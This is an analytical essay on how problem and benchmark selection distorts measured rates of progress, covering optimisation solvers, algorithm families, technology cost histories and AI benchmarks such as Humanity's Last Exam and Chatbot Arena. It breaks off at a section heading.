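Integer programming looks like one of the fastest-improving fields in Grace's survey, since some of its solvers had roughly doubled in speed every year. Grace cautions that the field had attracted attention because of its gains. The main evidence was a series of tests of a commercial solver, CPLEX, on 1,852 problems. The testers had started with a library of 2,791 and removed duplicates, a few problems they considered too hard and many they considered too easy. Grace also cites a production-planning problem that became about twice as fast to solve each year from 1988 to 2003, and thinks it was very likely chosen to show a large speed-up.

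Other comparisons give much lower rates. Doubling every year from 1991 to 2007 would make a solver 65,536 times as fast. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a direct test of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, which found the later version 67.9 times as fast on average, a gain of 30% a year. This may be too low. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the 30,000-second limit, and if testers count an unfinished run as ending at the limit, they understate the speed-up. But the doubling rate may be too high, because it rests on comparisons between successive versions, and small biases in such comparisons multiply.

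Koch and colleagues ran old and new solvers on the same modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020. Both generations solved 105 of the 339 problems within a day. On those 105, the new solvers were on average about 50 times as fast, an improvement of 22% a year.

This figure leaves out the most important progress. MIPLIB 2017, the latest edition of the library, has a benchmark set of 240 problems. On 149 of them, every old solver failed to finish within a day, while the new ones took 104 seconds on average. Researchers cannot calculate a speed-up for these problems because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. If they count each unfinished run as taking the full time limit, the result depends on the limit. With a limit of one hour, the speed-up on the benchmark set is 37. With a limit of 24 hours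 and a common penalty that counts each unfinished run as 100 times the limit, it is 8,125. The same tests can therefore yield estimates of annual speed-up anywhere from 20% to 57%. Koch and colleagues recommend reporting the speed-up on problems that both generations solved separately from the share that only the new one could solve.

Other exclusions favor the new solvers. The study excluded twelve problems that the new solvers couldn't finish within six hours, because the old solvers were unlikely to finish them either. Some of these problems had been in the library since 2003, and several remain unsolved. Since they show little or no visible progress, leaving them out raises the share of problems on which solvers have improved.

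An earlier edition of the library, MIPLIB 2010, comes closer to the kind of test Grace prefers. Its committee fixed a benchmark set of 87 problems in 2011, before the progress it would measure. Through the end of 2018, solvers became about 16% faster on the set each year, on the same hardware. Koch and colleagues point out that developers tuned their solvers to the library's problems, so even this rate may be too high.

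The following table converts the main results to yearly gains in speed, so that 19% less time appears as 24% more speed.

| Record | Choice of problems | Years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT competitions | Chosen by organisers for each competition | 2007–2011 | 24% |
| One of Marques-Silva's SAT problems | Chosen afterwards to show progress | 1994–2001 | about 200% |
| CPLEX, version by version | Library with many easy problems removed | 1991–2007 | about 100% |
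| CPLEX, 1991 version against 2007 version | 1,734 problems | 1991–2007 | 30% |
| Best solvers of each period | Problems that both generations solved | about 2001–2020 | 22% |
| MIPLIB 2010 benchmark set | Fixed in advance | 2011–2018 | 16% |

The records that people chose or compiled to show progress have the highest rates of improvement, as Grace would expect, but they also cover earlier years, when progress may really have been faster. Robert Bixby, who developed CPLEX, and colleagues found a twelvefold speed-up between its 1997 and 2002 versions, or 64% a year. A later study by Achterberg and Wunderling, which continued to 2012, found only a 4.71-fold speed-up over roughly the next decade.

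Attention to integer programming may also make progress in optimisation as a whole look faster than it is. Koch and colleagues applied the same method to linear programming, which doesn't require variables to be whole numbers, and found a ninefold speed-up in twenty years, or about 12% a year.

### Problems that were hard for the old solver

In Achterberg and Wunderling's study, the new version of CPLEX was on average 4.71 times as fast as the old one across 2,928 problems, but the speed-up reached 78.6 on problems that had been hard for an earlier version. Bixby and colleagues similarly found a twelvefold speed-up overall and a 528-fold speed-up on problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours.

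Part of this spread is real, because a solver has little room to improve on a problem that already takes a tenth of a second. The rest can come from selecting problems by the old solver's time, which varies partly by chance. Merely reordering a problem's constraints can change how long a solver takes. When Koch and colleagues shuffled each problem ten times, the old solvers' performance varied about twice as much as that of the new ones running on a single processor core.

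Suppose two versions of a solver are equally good, and each takes either 10 or 1,000 seconds on any problem, at random. If a tester keeps only the problems on which the old version took 1,000 seconds, the new one will take 10 seconds on half of them and 1,000 on the rest. The geometric mean speed-up is √(100 × 1) = 10, although the solver has not improved. If the tester does the same with the next version and multiplies the two speed-ups, the apparent total will be 100.

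Achterberg and Wunderling's remedy is to treat the versions symmetrically, classing each problem by the slower of their two times. In the example, the hard class contains three equally common kinds of problem: those slow for both versions, those slow only for the old one, and those slow only for the new one. Their speed-ups are 1, 100 and 1/100, which have a geometric mean of 1, so the false improvement disappears.

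The developers of Gurobi, a rival solver, used the same kind of classes to test a feature that simplifies problems before the search begins. Turning it off made the solver 1.58 times as slow on the whole test set, but 4.89 times as slow on problems where the slower run took at least 1,000 seconds. Symmetric selection removes the false gain, but the measured effect still differs greatly between easy and hard problems. Anyone who wants a single average has to decide how much weight to give the hard ones.

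Vendors have an incentive to choose benchmark problems that favour their own solvers. FICO's *MIP Benchmarking* criticises an unnamed competitor for picking subsets of the agreed benchmark set to support general claims about speed. FICO also sells a solver, but the objection is sound.

### How problems and algorithms select each other

Hooker argues that the set of standard problems is skewed even if every tester is honest. Problems usually enter the literature in papers that introduce a new algorithm, and those papers rarely appear unless the algorithm does well, so problems that existing methods can solve are more likely to become standard. New algorithms are then judged on the standard set, and a method with different strengths looks like a failure and may never be published. Hooker cites a suggestion that interior point methods, now a standard way to solve linear programs, might have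 seemed too unpromising to pursue if they had arrived a few years later, after the older methods had improved.

Koch and colleagues report that people rarely contribute a problem that a solver finished quickly on the first try. This bias seems to work in the opposite direction, but the two can reinforce each other, since both biases favor a problem that was hard for old methods and is easy for a new one. Such problems show the largest speed-ups. Practitioners also avoid formulating problems in ways that current solvers can't handle, so problems of that kind seldom reach a library.

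Public archives guard against some selection effects. According to Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, the organisers of a long-running series of solver tests at first chose all the problems themselves and later used shared libraries. They have archived their results since 2002, so nobody can quietly drop an old test that turned out badly, though an archive can't show which problems were never submitted.

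### Choosing problems by their features

The committee behind MIPLIB 2017 replaced much of its members' personal judgment with a documented procedure:

1. It put out an open call for problems and added most of those submitted for the 2010 edition, which gave 5,721 candidates.
2. It grouped problems that came from the same underlying model, so that it could limit how many of each it took. The largest group contained 360 versions of one production-planning problem.
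3. It simplified each problem slightly before comparing it with others, so that superficial differences in wording would not matter. This step exposed 55 problems as trivial or lacking any real whole-number choices, and the committee dropped them.
4. It described each remaining problem by 105 features, such as its size and the types of constraint in it.
5. It clustered problems with similar features, then used an integer program to select a collection balanced across the clusters.
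6. For the smaller benchmark set, it also ran eight solvers on the problems to judge their difficulty.

Some of the candidates had already gone through a separate selection, similar to a statistical survey, before the committee's procedure began. NEOS, a free online service, solved over a million integer programs for its users between 2014 and 2016. Researchers took 14,571 that had needed more than five minutes, removed outliers and suspected duplicates, and sorted the remaining 6,531 into clusters. They kept every problem in clusters of one or two, and randomly chose half of those in clusters of three to ten and about a tenth of those in larger clusters.

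Each problem on that list thus had a known chance of being drawn, called its inclusion probability. An analyst could estimate an average over the whole list by counting each problem from a large cluster about ten times. But problems that took under five minutes had no chance of selection, which is a coverage error, and the committee's later choices were not random. The final library is good for testing solvers on varied problems, but it can't show how fast the average NEOS user's problem is becoming easier to solve.

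In *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, Smith-Miles and Muñoz describe a way to look for kinds of problems that a test set lacks. Researchers first run several algorithms on many problems and record both the results and each problem's features. Software selects the features that best account for differences in difficulty and uses them to place each problem on a two-dimensional map. The limits of the features set the map's outer boundary, beyond which no problem can exist. A machine learning system marks each algorithm's "footprint", the area where it should perform well. Researchers then look for empty areas inside the boundary, generate new problems to fill them, and repeat the process.

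Researchers have applied the method to problems ranging from driverless cars to sports timetabling, according to *instancespace* (2025), which describes a software package for it. The method can show that a test set covers only a small part of its field. However, the size of a region on the map does not show how common or important its problems are, so a forecaster would still need to weight them. The map also depends on which features someone thought to measure. Researchers could start mapping AI tasks with human completion time and messiness, which Kwa and colleagues recorded, but these two features would hardly describe the whole range of work.

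Hooker doubts that anyone could recognise a representative set of problems, and would run controlled experiments instead of seeking one. The researcher lists factors that might affect performance, such as a problem's size and structure, and picks a few levels of each. Three sizes and two structures, for example, make six combinations. The researcher then generates many problems for each combination, measures the algorithm's average performance on them, and checks whether changing one factor affects performance when the others stay fixed.

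In one experiment of this kind, researchers compared SAT solvers that differed only in their rule for choosing the next variable, to test two explanations of why some rules work better than others. The results fitted the explanation that good rules simplify the remaining subproblems as much as possible, and contradicted the explanation that they make each subproblem as likely as possible to have a solution. Such experiments can show why an algorithm improved and on which problems the improvement should carry over. They can't measure the average rate of progress on real-world problems, because researchers deliberately use artificial test problems.

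### Using a fast sample as a high estimate

Grace thinks an unrepresentative sample can still be useful. A pattern that holds across many different domains probably holds in others too. A sample biased toward domains with fast progress can also show what the fastest progress looks like, if readers allow for the bias, and that is what matters to someone who wants to know how soon the first dangerous capability could arrive.

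This works when the sample is unrepresentative because it contains domains that really are fast, but not when the measured rate is itself exaggerated. Integer programming may well have been among the fastest-improving fields that Grace looked at, but a forecaster who took the yearly doubling measured for it as the high end would expect a thousandfold speed-up in ten years. At the 30% a year found by directly comparing CPLEX versions, the speed-up would be about fourteenfold. The high end could also be too low, because the fastest domain in a sample may not be the fastest that exists, so a sample chosen for its speed gives a high estimate of progress but not an upper limit. Grace's survey can't be used to work out how far its rates are from those of a typical algorithm. That would require drawing algorithms from a fuller list without regard to their progress.

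## Progress rates when algorithms and technologies are sampled from a full list

*Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Its main evidence was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better linear programming algorithms for a factor of about 43,000, or roughly a doubling every year. Grace thought someone had very likely chosen this problem to show a large speed-up. The report's only other figure was a 30,000-fold gain in mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2008, far above the 68-fold gain from the direct test of CPLEX's 1991 and 2007 versions. Both of the report's figures came from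 the same optimisation expert, Martin Grötschel.

The council picked this field because its progress was easy to measure. It thought that algorithms for speech recognition, translation and chess had also improved greatly, but their gains were partly in quality, which is harder to quantify than running time. Edward Lazowska, who co-chaired the working group behind the report, cited progress in language understanding and computer vision as evidence that the pattern held "well beyond more easily quantified benchmark tests", according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011).

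### A list taken from textbooks

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that linear programming might not be representative, and compiled a list of algorithms instead. They compared the courses of 20 leading computer science programmes and chose 11 subfields that most of them taught. For each subfield, they selected one popular textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, and collected problems from the chapters, subheadings and indexes of the resulting 57 books. To exclude teaching exercises, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, they required at least one research paper on each problem. This left 113 algorithm families, each consisting of the algorithms that solve one problem, such as sorting a list. They then traced the families' histories through more than 1,137 papers.

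Their measure of progress is the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case, as a function of the input size n. They keep only the fastest-growing term and drop its constant, so 0.5(n² + n) becomes n². If a family's best algorithm improves over t years, then

gain per year = (old steps / new steps)^(1/t) − 1.

One family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, adding up every run takes about n³ steps. Between 1977 and 1982, researchers cut this to n², then n log n, then n. The total gain is a factor of n², or a million for a list of a thousand numbers and a trillion for a list of a million. Averaged over forty years, a trillionfold gain is a doubling every year, but all of it came in the first five. Algorithms typically improve in such jumps, so a family's average rate is a poor predictor of its progress over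 the next few years.

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year because their first algorithms needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with n and later ones did not. Sherry and Thompson compared each family's improvement with that of hardware, using a standard processor benchmark that rose roughly a third each year between 1978 and 2017. The last column of the table comes from an earlier draft of their paper, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, which divided the same textbooks' problems into 128 families.

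| Problem size | Median gain per year | Families that beat hardware | Families that beat hardware, earlier draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% | 17% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% | 45% |

The medians are the same in both versions, so the results depend little on how Sherry and Thompson grouped the problems, though both versions would share any bias in the choice of textbooks.

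The council was right that algorithms had improved more than hardware in many areas, but its example was far from typical. The mean is also a poor summary, because it would be at least 140% a year even if no family outside the fastest 14% had improved.

Sherry and Thompson changed the measure as well as the sample, so the gap between their medians and the council's yearly doubling isn't purely a selection effect. The council measured running time on one practical problem, whereas Sherry and Thompson counted worst-case steps. They also count a change from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement, since large problems remain infeasible either way. By that rule, integer programming solvers have made no progress, although they now solve many practical problems that they once couldn't.

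Dropping the constants could have distorted the results in the other direction. Some fast methods of multiplying matrices, for example, have constants so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation. They therefore reconstructed fuller step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families and found nearly the same improvements.

### Problems that the list misses or that cannot improve

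Textbook authors choose problems they consider important, and a problem whose algorithms have repeatedly improved makes good teaching material. This probably tilts the list toward fast progress. The older textbooks reduce this bias somewhat, because an author in the 1960s couldn't know which problems would later get better algorithms. Comparing the algorithm families in those books with families added later would give an idea of how much hindsight matters.

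The list also has a coverage error that could make progress look either faster or slower than it was. It includes only exact algorithms, which guarantee the best answer to a precisely defined problem, so it leaves out approximate methods and loosely defined problems, such as finding the edges of objects in a picture. Sherry and Thompson also set aside measures such as chess ratings, because chess programs have no provably best answer. Progress on exact algorithms slowed after the 1970s, and one explanation they offer is that researchers moved to approximate ones. If so, the list misses much of the recent progress.

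Some families showed no progress because none was possible. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Emily Liu and colleagues on the same list, which found that 64% of the algorithms were already optimal, meaning that no algorithm for the same problem can have a slower-growing step count. These include algorithms for problems that saw progress before reaching their limit. Algorithms for the largest-sum problem, for instance, improved enormously until they reached the limit set by having to read all n numbers. A rate of zero can mean that a problem is too hard, that nobody worked on it, or that its first algorithm was already optimal, and a forecaster should treat these cases differently. Past rates also overstate future progress of this kind, since most of the list has no room left to improve.

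### The same list with a different measure

Rome and colleagues measured how much working memory the algorithms need, splitting some ambiguous families to give 118 in total. Nearly 80% of the families had made no progress since their first algorithm, so the median gain was zero at every problem size. The median gain in speed was 6 to 28% a year. In the families that did improve, memory needs fell faster than the access speed of memory chips rose (about 3% a year since 2000), and in most cases faster than the chips' capacity grew (24% a year).

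Only 14% of the papers that introduced an algorithm analysed its memory use, and later work covered another 9%. Rome and colleagues worked out most of the missing values themselves, for a total of more than 800 algorithms. A survey of published values alone would have covered less than a quarter of the algorithms, with no way to tell whether they were typical.

So speed, which researchers usually track, did improve faster than memory use, which they neglected. Their choice of target may explain the difference, since Rome and colleagues suggest that researchers may care less about memory. But memory use also has less room to improve. In 84% of the families, the best algorithm's memory use grows no faster than the input, while the number of steps grows that slowly in only 39%. In 17% of the families, no single algorithm is best on both measures, so a user may have to use more memory to gain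 speed. Tracking speed alone makes progress in those families look better than it is.

### Predicting rates from patents

Patents provide a fuller list of technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorted US patents into 1,757 domains, each containing inventions that perform the same function using the same scientific principles. Together the domains cover 97% of US patents, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

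Researchers had measured long-run performance in only 30 technologies, which accounted for less than 15% of patents. Singh and colleagues used those 30 to relate a technology's rate of improvement to how central its patents are in the patent citation network, then used that relationship to predict rates for all the technology domains. The predicted rates averaged 19% a year, and 83% of them were below 25%. Only 201 domains, about one in nine, were predicted to improve faster than computer chips.

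Most of those fast domains were in software. Singh told MIT News that in software, as in clinical medicine, people had rarely if ever taken such measurements. The missing measurements may have hidden some of the fastest technologies, the opposite of the skew Grace worried about. But the evidence is weak, because the model gives its highest rates to domains with almost no measurements to check them against. The version published in 2021, *Technological Improvement Rate Predictions for All Technologies*, replaced "estimates" in the title with "predictions", which describes the results more accurately.

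The researchers found little relationship between the number of patents in a domain and its rate of improvement. If patent counts are a fair proxy for attention, choosing technologies for their popularity would not distort an average rate much. But patent counts reflect what inventors work on, which may differ from the technologies whose performance people choose to measure.

### Dropping technologies that did not improve

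Analysts also shape a sample when they clean their data. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost histories for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and used 53 of them to test how well past trends predict future costs. They chose technologies mainly by whether data were available, so much of the sample depended on what others had already compiled. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and the chemical data come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

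They removed the other 13 technologies because a statistical test did not show that their costs were falling. These included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They state this rule openly, and it suits their purpose of studying technologies that improve. But taking the remaining 53 as typical would overestimate progress. Averaging the rates in the paper's table gives a fall in cost of about 10% a year for the 53 and about 8% for all 66.

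The average depends more on which fast technologies happened to be available. Five of the 53 technologies (transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) account for almost half of the total improvement. Without them, the average fall is about 6% a year.

The test also favoured steady progress over fast progress. Brazilian ethanol became about 5% cheaper each year, but its price fluctuated so much that it failed the test. Carbon black, a pigment and rubber additive, passed with a steady price decline of 1% a year.

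A filter like this can make forecasting look easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making forecasts from the data available in earlier years. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no clear bias, but over longer periods costs tended to fall more slowly than predicted. The filter used each technology's whole record, including the years to be forecast, so a technology that improved at first and then stalled was more likely to be excluded. Without the filter, the long-range forecasts would probably have been less accurate. The main results held up when Farmer and Lafond removed half of the technologies at random, but that check did not include the 13 they had already excluded.

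### Why the results don't transfer directly to AI

The effect of using a fuller sample varied widely. In the cost data, restoring the excluded technologies lowers the average rate of progress by about a fifth. For algorithms, the typical rate is between a quarter and a seventeenth of the rate in the council's example, depending on problem size, though part of that gap comes from measuring progress differently. The patent study suggests that the unmeasured technologies include many of the fastest-improving ones. So there is no standard amount by which a forecaster could reduce an AI trend to correct for selection.

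Progress is also more closely linked across AI capabilities than across algorithms. A better way to sort lists usually does nothing for matrix multiplication, whereas a new general-purpose AI system can improve at programming, translation and medical questions all at once. Half of the algorithm families made no progress, and it would therefore be surprising if the same were true of AI capability domains. METR also found similar trends in several scorable domains, which suggests that rates of progress vary less in AI.

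Mathematicians can prove that a sorting algorithm is optimal, but nobody can prove that an AI system has reached the best possible performance at negotiating or running a laboratory. When a benchmark saturates, the capability it tests may still improve. The share of exact algorithms that have stopped improving therefore can't be used to estimate the share of AI capabilities that will stop.

Sherry and Thompson's list also excludes problems with inexact answers, which are the kind AI systems mostly work on. Repeating the exercise for AI would require a different list and a unit of progress that means the same thing across very different tasks. Step counts provide such a unit for algorithms, but costs only partly do so for technologies. Farmer and Lafond, for example, treat television sets from different decades as the same product, although their quality improved dramatically.

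## How AI benchmarks are chosen, kept and dropped

Researchers design AI benchmarks one at a time rather than drawing them from anything like Sherry and Thompson's list of algorithms. Other researchers adopt a few, developers publish some of the scores, and newer tests replace those that are no longer useful. Any of these steps could bias the set of tracked benchmarks toward domains where AI improves fast, but the evidence points mainly to design.

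### What designers pick

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks presented at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded where each benchmark's questions came from and how its designers scored the answers. In 81% of the benchmarks, designers scored at least some answers by exact matching, in which a program checks whether an answer is identical to the one on file. In 41%, exact matching was the only scoring method. Only 13% of the benchmarks involved any human ratings, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

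Exact matching lets researchers test each new system easily, and forecasters need repeated tests to extrapolate a trend. But it works only for tasks with a single agreed answer, so designers who just want easy scoring end up with verifiable tasks, on which AI may also improve faster. Because Bean and colleagues did not measure rates of progress, their figures show that this filter exists but not how large its effect is.

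Random sampling is rare even within a benchmark. Designers relied on it entirely in only 7% of cases. In 12% they took all their questions from readily available datasets, and in another 27% they took some. These percentages are rough, because reviewers who separately classified the same paper agreed only moderately. Borrowed questions can have hidden quirks. For example, AIME, an American school mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score doesn't show that a system can handle larger ones.

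Even a random sample of tasks comes from a range that the designer has already defined. 43% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, so a domain that already has one benchmark tends to get more.

Designers also want a test that current systems mostly fail, because if scores start near the maximum, the test soon stops distinguishing between systems. But they have a reason to avoid tasks that look hopeless, since a test on which every system scores zero can't rank them. Together, these preferences favour tasks that AI is about to learn. It is hard to tell how strongly, because there is usually no record of rejected ideas.

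### Humanity's Last Exam

One well-documented case of filtering on failure is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. They built it after leading systems had passed 90% on an older test called MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) sets out the procedure:

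1. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions, with $500,000 in prizes on offer. Each question needed a short, known answer that a program could check.
2. Software put each question to several leading systems. A short-answer question went forward only if every system failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.
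3. Reviewers with graduate degrees cut these to about 6,000 candidates, and then to the public set and a private one.

The low scores at launch therefore measure performance on the questions that passed screening, not on the typical question an expert would ask. Mathematics makes up 41% of the set. The rules also barred open-ended questions and anything related to weapons of mass destruction, so the test omits, by design, some of the knowledge that matters most for safety.

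The creators avoided one error that filtering can cause, an artificial starting score of zero, by publishing scores from fresh runs on the finished test. The systems they had used as filters scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on those runs. They attribute these nonzero scores to randomness in the systems' answers and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects that the filter still gives newer systems an artificial advantage. The objection is right in principle, but the advantage looks small here. DeepSeek R1, which was about as strong as OpenAI's o1 and was not used in the filtering, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, while o1 scored 8.0% on the full set. Claude 4 Sonnet, a later system that was also not used in the filtering, scored 7.8%.

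Scores have since risen far more than the filter could explain. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 53% in June 2026 despite refusing to answer 9% of the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. By October, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.4%.

| Date | System | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (launch) | o1 | 8.0% | −2.4 |
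| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | −1.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 0.1 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% | 0.5 |

Measured in log-odds, progress slowed from 0.19 a month between the first two rows to 0.12 a month between the next two, although it looks steady in percentage points, at about 2.5 and then 2.8 a month. Errors in the answer key don't explain the slowdown. Experts in an audit disagreed with about 15% of the answers, but treating 85% as the highest possible score still gives a drop, from 0.20 to 0.14. If the filter did hold o1 back slightly, that would have exaggerated the early pace. Because different groups ran the tests, a forecaster shouldn't rely heavily on any of these rates.

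### Which tests catch on

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) traced 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision up to 2021. Only about half had results from three or more dates, and the rest had too few to show a usable trend. The most used 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and in computer vision the top 5% appeared in as many as the rest. The study may understate how much some benchmarks were used, because Ott and colleagues estimate that their source, a public repository called Papers With Code, held only about a third of all record-setting results.

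Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones to find out what makes a benchmark popular. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard and half had a first or last author at a top university or company. None of the unpopular ones had a leaderboard, and 20% had such an author. Popular datasets also covered more kinds of task. None of these traits has an obvious link to how fast AI improves, so adoption may reduce the number of benchmarks tracked without biasing the set much toward faster or slower progress. But the study did not test whether early progress on a benchmark attracts users.

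Popularity among researchers is also a poor guide to what other people need. In a separate study, the same team compared medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians most wanted AI to take over. The most urgent of these tasks, such as documentation and administrative work, had no benchmarks.

The team also sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. Of these, 460 rose steadily, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before rising suddenly. The real share of flat curves is probably higher, because a curve was included only if researchers had set at least five successive records over a year or more. This rule left 654 of the 3,765 benchmarks and excluded any on which nobody had made progress.

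### Which scores get published

Developers choose which benchmarks to report when they announce a system. Wohnig and colleagues argue that this lets them highlight favourable results and create an illusion of all-round ability, but Ho and colleagues' comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks suggests that the average effect is small.

A developer can also test several versions of a system and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous systems and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each system. The paper found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had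 its own models on the site.

The researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one model to measure the benefit. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores have overlapping confidence intervals and that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows. The intervals do overlap, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

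If the published margins of error, about 21 points either way, are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then be rated roughly 22 points too high on average, by luck. Doubling the number of variants to 54 would add only about 3 points. Private testing can therefore raise a developer's ratings once and reorder a crowded leaderboard, but it can't sustain a rising trend for years.

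Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest larger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

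The site also stopped showing many models to voters without announcing it. The researchers counted 205 such removals among 243 public models, while the official list had 47. Of the 205, 64% were models whose weights anyone can download. Removals can make ratings unreliable, because the rating formula needs enough direct or indirect comparisons to link every model to the others.

Arena, as the site is now called, has since tightened its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, a developer must confirm in writing that the version tested before release is the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. This stops a developer from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but the developer can still choose among variants first.

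### Which scaling curves look smooth

Training a large AI model is expensive, so developers train small ones first and extrapolate. They can predict fairly reliably how a larger model's error in predicting text will fall. Predicting its score on a particular task is harder. In the best case, the score follows a simple curve,

score = a × exp(c × x) + b,

where x is the model's prediction error on a set of text kept aside for testing, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models.

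Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores improve predictably as models get better at predicting text. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study, many of them well-known benchmarks, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores declined, rose before falling, varied too much to fit a curve, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. Someone who had seen only the smooth curves would have greatly overestimated how predictable AI is.

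This shows how much room researchers have to select tasks, but it doesn't show that they have hidden the awkward ones. The data on all 46 tasks came from a published study, and Lourie and colleagues did not count which curves other papers choose to display. Some of the irregularity also comes from the experiments themselves. They could compare two studies on 10 tasks, and the pattern differed on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one study and improved smoothly in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models in that study were too similar in quality. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a better scoring method removes some but not all of the irregularity, and prediction error tracks ability closely when the training data stay the same.

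Progress on a task can be irregular without being slow. Tasks on which scores jump suddenly may be the most worrying for safety, because results from small models give little warning of the jump. A forecaster who relies on smooth curves is therefore more at risk of being overconfident in a date than of favoring early dates.

### How tests wear out

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measured saturation across 60 text benchmarks. The researchers drew candidates from highly cited papers and from 61 reports by major developers. Those reports used 190 different benchmarks, and a benchmark taken from them had to appear in at least five. The researchers then added tests to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages.

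They count a benchmark as saturated when its leading systems are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has achieved. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE,

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. An S near 1 means that chance could easily explain the whole gap among the leaders. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation (0.7 or more), and 14 of those had very high saturation (0.9 or more).

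The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on how S treats test size. To stop huge test sets from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root. If the best system scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%, treating the 400 questions as 20 gives a standard error of about 10 points and an S of 0.8, which counts as high. Using all 400 gives 2.3 points and an S of 0.01. When the researchers used the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half are saturated. S can also be high when the top systems have similar low scores, so some of the 29 benchmarks counted as saturated may be ones on which AI has stopped improving at a low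 score.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 55% of those more than five years old and 43% of those released in the past two years, but the trend could be due to chance. The study may also understate this trend, because it included only benchmarks with up-to-date leaderboards, and many old tests that saturated have probably lost theirs because researchers moved on. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help prevent saturation, though only 8 of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age, and so did those with more questions.

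Some tests now become too easy within months. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10% in early 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 was scoring about 88%, the news site The Decoder reported.

When a test becomes too easy, designers usually build a harder one in the same domain, so the domain continues to be tracked. Artificial Analysis lists three successive versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and a harder successor to MMLU. Ott and colleagues saw the same pattern earlier in language processing, where no established task stopped producing new records altogether. From 2019 on, many individual benchmarks did stop producing them, but these weren't concentrated in any particular type of task. This is some evidence that retiring tests adds little skew and mostly preserves any skew from the original choice of domains.

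Replacing benchmarks affects what forecasters see. Scores on each new test start near the bottom of the scale, and the test falls out of use when they are near the top, so most tests in current use have rising scores.

### Tests built to be hard for AI

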